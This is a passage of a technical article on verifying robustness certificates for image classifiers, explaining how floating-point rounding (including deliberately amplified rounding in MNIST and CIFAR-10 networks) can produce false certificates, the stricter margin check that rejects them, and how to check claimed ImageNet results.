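Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the large numbers amplify the rounding errors about a million times. The network kept 98.33% clean accuracy, and Murray found 24 test images with false certificates at radius 0.3. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 such images.

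Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. A certificate now needs

margin > K·ε + rounding error at the image + largest rounding error within the radius,

where K bounds how fast the gap between the two scores can change. This check rejected every known false certificate. It also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven allowance for rounding, which cut the CIFAR-10 calculation to 19.5 seconds.

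The stricter check also rejects many valid certificates. On CIFAR-10, the share of images with a certificate fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, and certified accuracy fell from 35.95% to 16.96%. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised certified accuracy to 27.52%. On MNIST, the drop was only 0.2 points. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10 mainly because the error bound grows with the length of the input vector, which is 207 times the radius for an average CIFAR-10 image. A network with the same architecture lost about one point on handwritten characters, where the ratio was 35.

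### A final check for a billion-parameter network

The problem is harder for LipNeXt, because Hu and colleagues train it in bfloat16 and its matrices are only approximately orthogonal between corrections. Each of its 32 blocks multiplies by one matrix once and by another twice, making 96 multiplications. Suppose every matrix can stretch a vector by 0.1%. The bound for the blocks is then 1.001⁹⁶ = 1.10, and a claimed radius of 36/255 is really 32.7/255. Judging by how certified accuracy falls with radius in LipNeXt and BRONet, correcting the radius would lower certified accuracy on ImageNet by about 1 to 1.5 points.

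The correction after the last epoch should remove most of the drift from training, but the final matrices still need checking. The check must use the numbers the deployed network multiplies by, because rounding an orthogonal matrix to bfloat16, for example, generally leaves it slightly non-orthogonal.

Gram iteration converges slowly for such matrices because their singular values are nearly equal. After 12 rounds on an orthogonal 4,096×4,096 matrix, the bound is still 0.1% too high. A single 64-bit matrix product gives a better check. If E = XᵀX − I, the largest singular value of X is at most √(1 + ‖E‖) plus an allowance for rounding in the product, where ‖E‖ is the Frobenius norm of E. The check must also cover the first and last layers.

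Rounding in the forward pass is the harder part. Murray's bounds are useful only if the layer width times the format's relative rounding error is far below 1. For a width of 4,096 in bfloat16, the result is 16, so the bounds are useless. GPUs often add bfloat16 products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the actual error, but a proof would have to account for both formats.

In 32-bit arithmetic the product is only 0.0002, but the error bounds are still too loose. As a vector, an average 224×224 image is about seven times as long as a CIFAR-10 image, and each multiplication by a matrix with random-looking entries could add an error of about 2.5. Certification at 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2. The actual errors are probably much smaller, but the formula can't be used to prove it.

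In 64-bit arithmetic, the same estimate gives a total error of about a millionth. Running the billion-parameter network this way on all 50,000 validation images would take about 3×10¹⁶ operations, probably less than an hour on one H100. The resulting certificates would cover the 64-bit version of the network, not a faster bfloat16 version. Nobody seems to have published such a check for LipNeXt.

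### Reading a claimed ImageNet result

- Check whether the result is for full-size or 64×64 images, and for all 1,000 classes or a subset.
- Find the norm, the radius and the pixel scale, and convert them before comparing results.
- See whether the guarantee is deterministic. For randomized smoothing, look for the error rate and the number of noisy copies.
- Look for a score on all 50,000 validation images or a random sample with a margin of error, not the first few hundred.
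- For branch-and-bound, note the time limit and hardware, and make sure that unsettled images count as failures.
- For a Lipschitz network, look for an upper bound on the constant, computed after training from the deployed weights, and for the arithmetic the certificate covers.
- If the system chooses between several networks, check that the proof covers the choice.
- Compare certified accuracy with accuracy under a strong attack at the same radius. If any certified image changes class, the certificate is false.
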